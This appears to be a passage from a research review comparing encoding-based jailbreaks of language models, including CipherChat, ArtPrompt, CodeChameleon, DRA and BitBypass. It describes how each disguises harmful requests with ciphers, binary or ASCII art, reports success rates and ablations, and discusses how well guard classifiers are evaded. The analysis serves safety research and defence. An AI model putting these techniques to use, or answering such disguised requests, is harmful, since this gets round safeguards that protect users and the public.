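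| Attack | What it hides | Form of the code | Does the model already know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | Whole request | Morse code, ASCII codes, Caesar cipher and others | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| ArtPrompt | Usually one word | Letters drawn with characters | Only poorly |
| CodeChameleon | Whole request | Words rearranged by a custom rule | No; the prompt supplies a decoding function |
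| DRA | Whole request | Scattered letters and pieces of words | No; the prompt explains the puzzle |
| BitBypass | Usually one word | Binary digits | Yes |

The papers count successes in different ways and used different models, so their success rates don't show which attack is strongest.

### Hiding a word or a whole request

Encoding a whole request leaves little for a filter to recognize, but it gives the model more chances to make decoding mistakes. When only one word is encoded, the model can use the rest of the sentence to guess it. ArtPrompt, which draws words in ASCII art, relies heavily on this context because models read ASCII art poorly. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, recognized about 25% of single characters drawn this way and about 3% of sequences of two to four characters.

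ArtPrompt still succeeded 36% of the time on average across five models, and 52% when the attacker could use several styles of lettering. These figures count only responses with the highest possible harm score. The models must often have worked out the hidden word from its context.

The success of ArtPrompt and BitBypass doesn't seem to depend much on exactly how many words they hide. Hiding two words instead of one lowered ArtPrompt's average only slightly, from 36% to 32%, and BitBypass performed about the same with two or more hidden words.

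### Codes the model knows and codes it must learn

CipherChat worked only when the model had already learned the code. Human raters judged 100% of GPT-4's replies in ASCII codes natural and relevant, compared with 94% in the Caesar cipher and 86% in Morse code. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 48% for ASCII and zero for the other two. Yuan and colleagues also invented a cipher by matching letters at random, but it failed even when they gave the model more than ten examples.

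CodeChameleon avoids this limit by including a decoding function in the prompt. As in BitBypass, the model has to follow the function as text because nothing runs it. When Lv and colleagues removed the function, CodeChameleon's success rate on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 fell by 30.5 to 47 percentage points. BitBypass's success rate barely fell without its own function, probably because the chat models could already decode binary, whereas no model could have learned CodeChameleon's custom rules beforehand.

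The decoding doesn't have to be perfect. In a separate check, the Llama 2 models recovered the exact wording of at most 14% of CodeChameleon's requests but kept the meaning of 86% to 97%, as rated by another model.

### How much the instructions do

CipherChat's system prompt assigns the model a role, explains the cipher and gives a few examples of harmful questions with harmful answers, all written in the cipher. With ASCII codes and requests about crime, 68% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, the figure fell to 2%.

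They also ran a version in which the instructions mentioned a cipher but the examples, the request and the reply were all in ordinary language. About 71% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe, slightly more than with ASCII codes. When the instructions mentioned English instead of a cipher, only 1% were unsafe.

This is close to the control that the BitBypass tests lack. It shows that an attack can seem to depend on a code when the surrounding text is enough to make it succeed. It doesn't show that BitBypass works this way, because BitBypass contains no harmful examples and Yuan and colleagues tested older models.

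CodeChameleon provides evidence in the other direction. Its prompt also discourages refusals, but it rarely worked when the request was in plain words. Encoding the request raised the success rate by 63 percentage points inside the programming task and by 24 inside instructions in ordinary prose, so the surrounding text mattered too. These two results make it hard to guess what a control would show for BitBypass.

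DRA has the model rebuild the request in its own reply partly to exploit a weakness in safety training. Liu and colleagues argue that harmful text appears far more often in users' messages than in model replies during that training, so a model gets few examples of refusing once the harmful text is in its own reply. DRA also adds instructions that steer the reply toward cooperation, and it adjusts the disguise after a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 89% of requests sent to GPT-4 through the API.

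BitBypass and DRA both have the model recover hidden text, and both then use instructions to keep it from refusing. BitBypass had better average results in Nakka and Saxena's tests.

### Is it a new direction?

Nakka and Saxena call BitBypass "A New Direction in Jailbreaking" in their paper's subtitle and give two main reasons. They write that earlier encoding-based jailbreaks transform the entire request into something people can't read, while BitBypass transforms one sensitive word. They also describe it as the only jailbreak in the literature to use a bitstream as the disguise.

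ArtPrompt had already used most of BitBypass's single-word method. It picks out a word likely to cause a refusal, leaves a gap in the sentence, supplies the word in another form and tells the model how to recover it. By default, it hides one word. Nakka and Saxena cite ArtPrompt among earlier black-box attacks, but they omit it from their tests and from the passage that compares BitBypass with other encodings.

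The idea of disguising individual words is older still. Wei and colleagues discussed replacing sensitive words with synonyms or splitting them into pieces. They also tested an attack in which GPT-4 chose the phrases to split. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude.

The argument about binary is stronger, since none of the four related attacks writes a word in zeros and ones, but the novelty is small. CipherChat had used ASCII codes, and BitBypass writes codes from the same table in base two. Base64 is even closer because it encodes the same bits. In binary, "cat" is 01100011 01100001 01110100. Base64 splits those 24 digits into groups of six (011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100) and writes each group as one character, which gives Y2F0.

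Nakka and Saxena also say that their approach doesn't rely on prompt engineering, but their ablations contradict this. An experiment in *Jailbroken* shows that a system prompt can make a jailbreak work without any encoding. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a role-play jailbreak from a public website. It succeeded on none of the 32 requests as a user message, but on 53% of them as a system prompt. Later models may weigh system prompts differently.

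BitBypass is better described as a new variant of a known kind of attack. It differs from ArtPrompt by hiding a word in binary, which models read well, instead of in ASCII art, which they read badly. A direct comparison would encode the same word both ways and keep the surrounding instructions the same. If binary worked better, BitBypass would have a practical advantage over ArtPrompt, which would matter to defenders whether or not the idea was new.

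### What stronger models change

Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would learn to read more codes, making them vulnerable to more attacks. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow requests in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, but Wei and colleagues suggested that its successor might. Researchers at Anthropic have since measured how well newer models perform when requests use encoding or other jailbreaks.

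*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, but did not include BitBypass. It applied the jailbreaks to multiple-choice biology questions and compared each model's accuracy with its normal score. Because the questions were harmless, the test measured how much ability a model kept under a jailbreak, not whether it would refuse.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. If both normally answered 80% of questions correctly, these losses would leave Haiku at about 54% and Opus at about 74%. The averages cover all 28 jailbreaks, including those without a cipher.

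Success at decoding explains much of the difference in accuracy on ciphers. In responses from three of the models to one set of difficult science questions, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, even for the strongest models.

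Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce a model's ability more. Once the researchers accounted for length, a prompt's perplexity added no useful information about the loss. This is another reason to doubt Nakka and Saxena's view that high perplexity means a model can't understand a prompt. BitBypass adds hundreds of tokens, but the model has to decode only one word and replies in ordinary language. A capable model probably loses little ability, though nobody appears to have measured this.

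The researchers also used 25 harmful biology requests to test the classifier that Anthropic had deployed with three of the models. This classifier checks the request and the response together. Most of the jailbreaks rarely evaded it. Some complex ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' ability by roughly a third.

Some of those evasions may have been useless to an attacker, because the test counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block, even if the response was garbled or mistaken. The attack that best combined evasion and retained ability placed text found by a computer search before the request, instead of using a cipher. It evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

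### Better decoding helps both sides

Better decoding helps an attacker because the model answers the intended question more accurately and can handle more codes. Models can now handle a wider range of codes than when Yuan and colleagues' invented cipher failed. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer models can still answer harmful requests through ciphers taught in the prompt, though results vary across models.

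A model's ability to read a code also helps defenders, because the model has to decode a request before it can refuse it for what it asks. A model that can't read a code can only guess, or treat everything in that code as suspicious. In a small CipherChat test, 96% of Claude 2's replies to requests in ASCII codes were natural and relevant, and none were unsafe. So a model can read a code and still respond safely, at least for one model and one code. Claude 2 didn't resist every disguise, though. ArtPrompt succeeded against it on 52% of requests when it could use several styles of lettering.

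Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of better reading more directly by training GPT-3.5 to recognize letters drawn with characters. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to 72%, but the share of ArtPrompt responses with the highest harm score fell only from 72% to 64%. That is a difference of four out of 50 requests, too few to establish that the training made the model safer.

The same applies to the separate models that check prompts and responses. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a defender can detect encoded attacks by decoding them and inspecting the content. But Wei and colleagues warned that a filter can't flag Base64 if it can't read it, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The open guard models do poorly on encoded text because they fall short of that standard. If a company improves its chat model's decoding without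 improving the guard's, an attacker can use codes that only the chat model can read.

A guard that checks the response to a BitBypass prompt doesn't have to decode anything, because the response is in plain text. Checking the response works less well against CipherChat and other attacks that encode both the request and the answer, because the guard then has to decode the answer.
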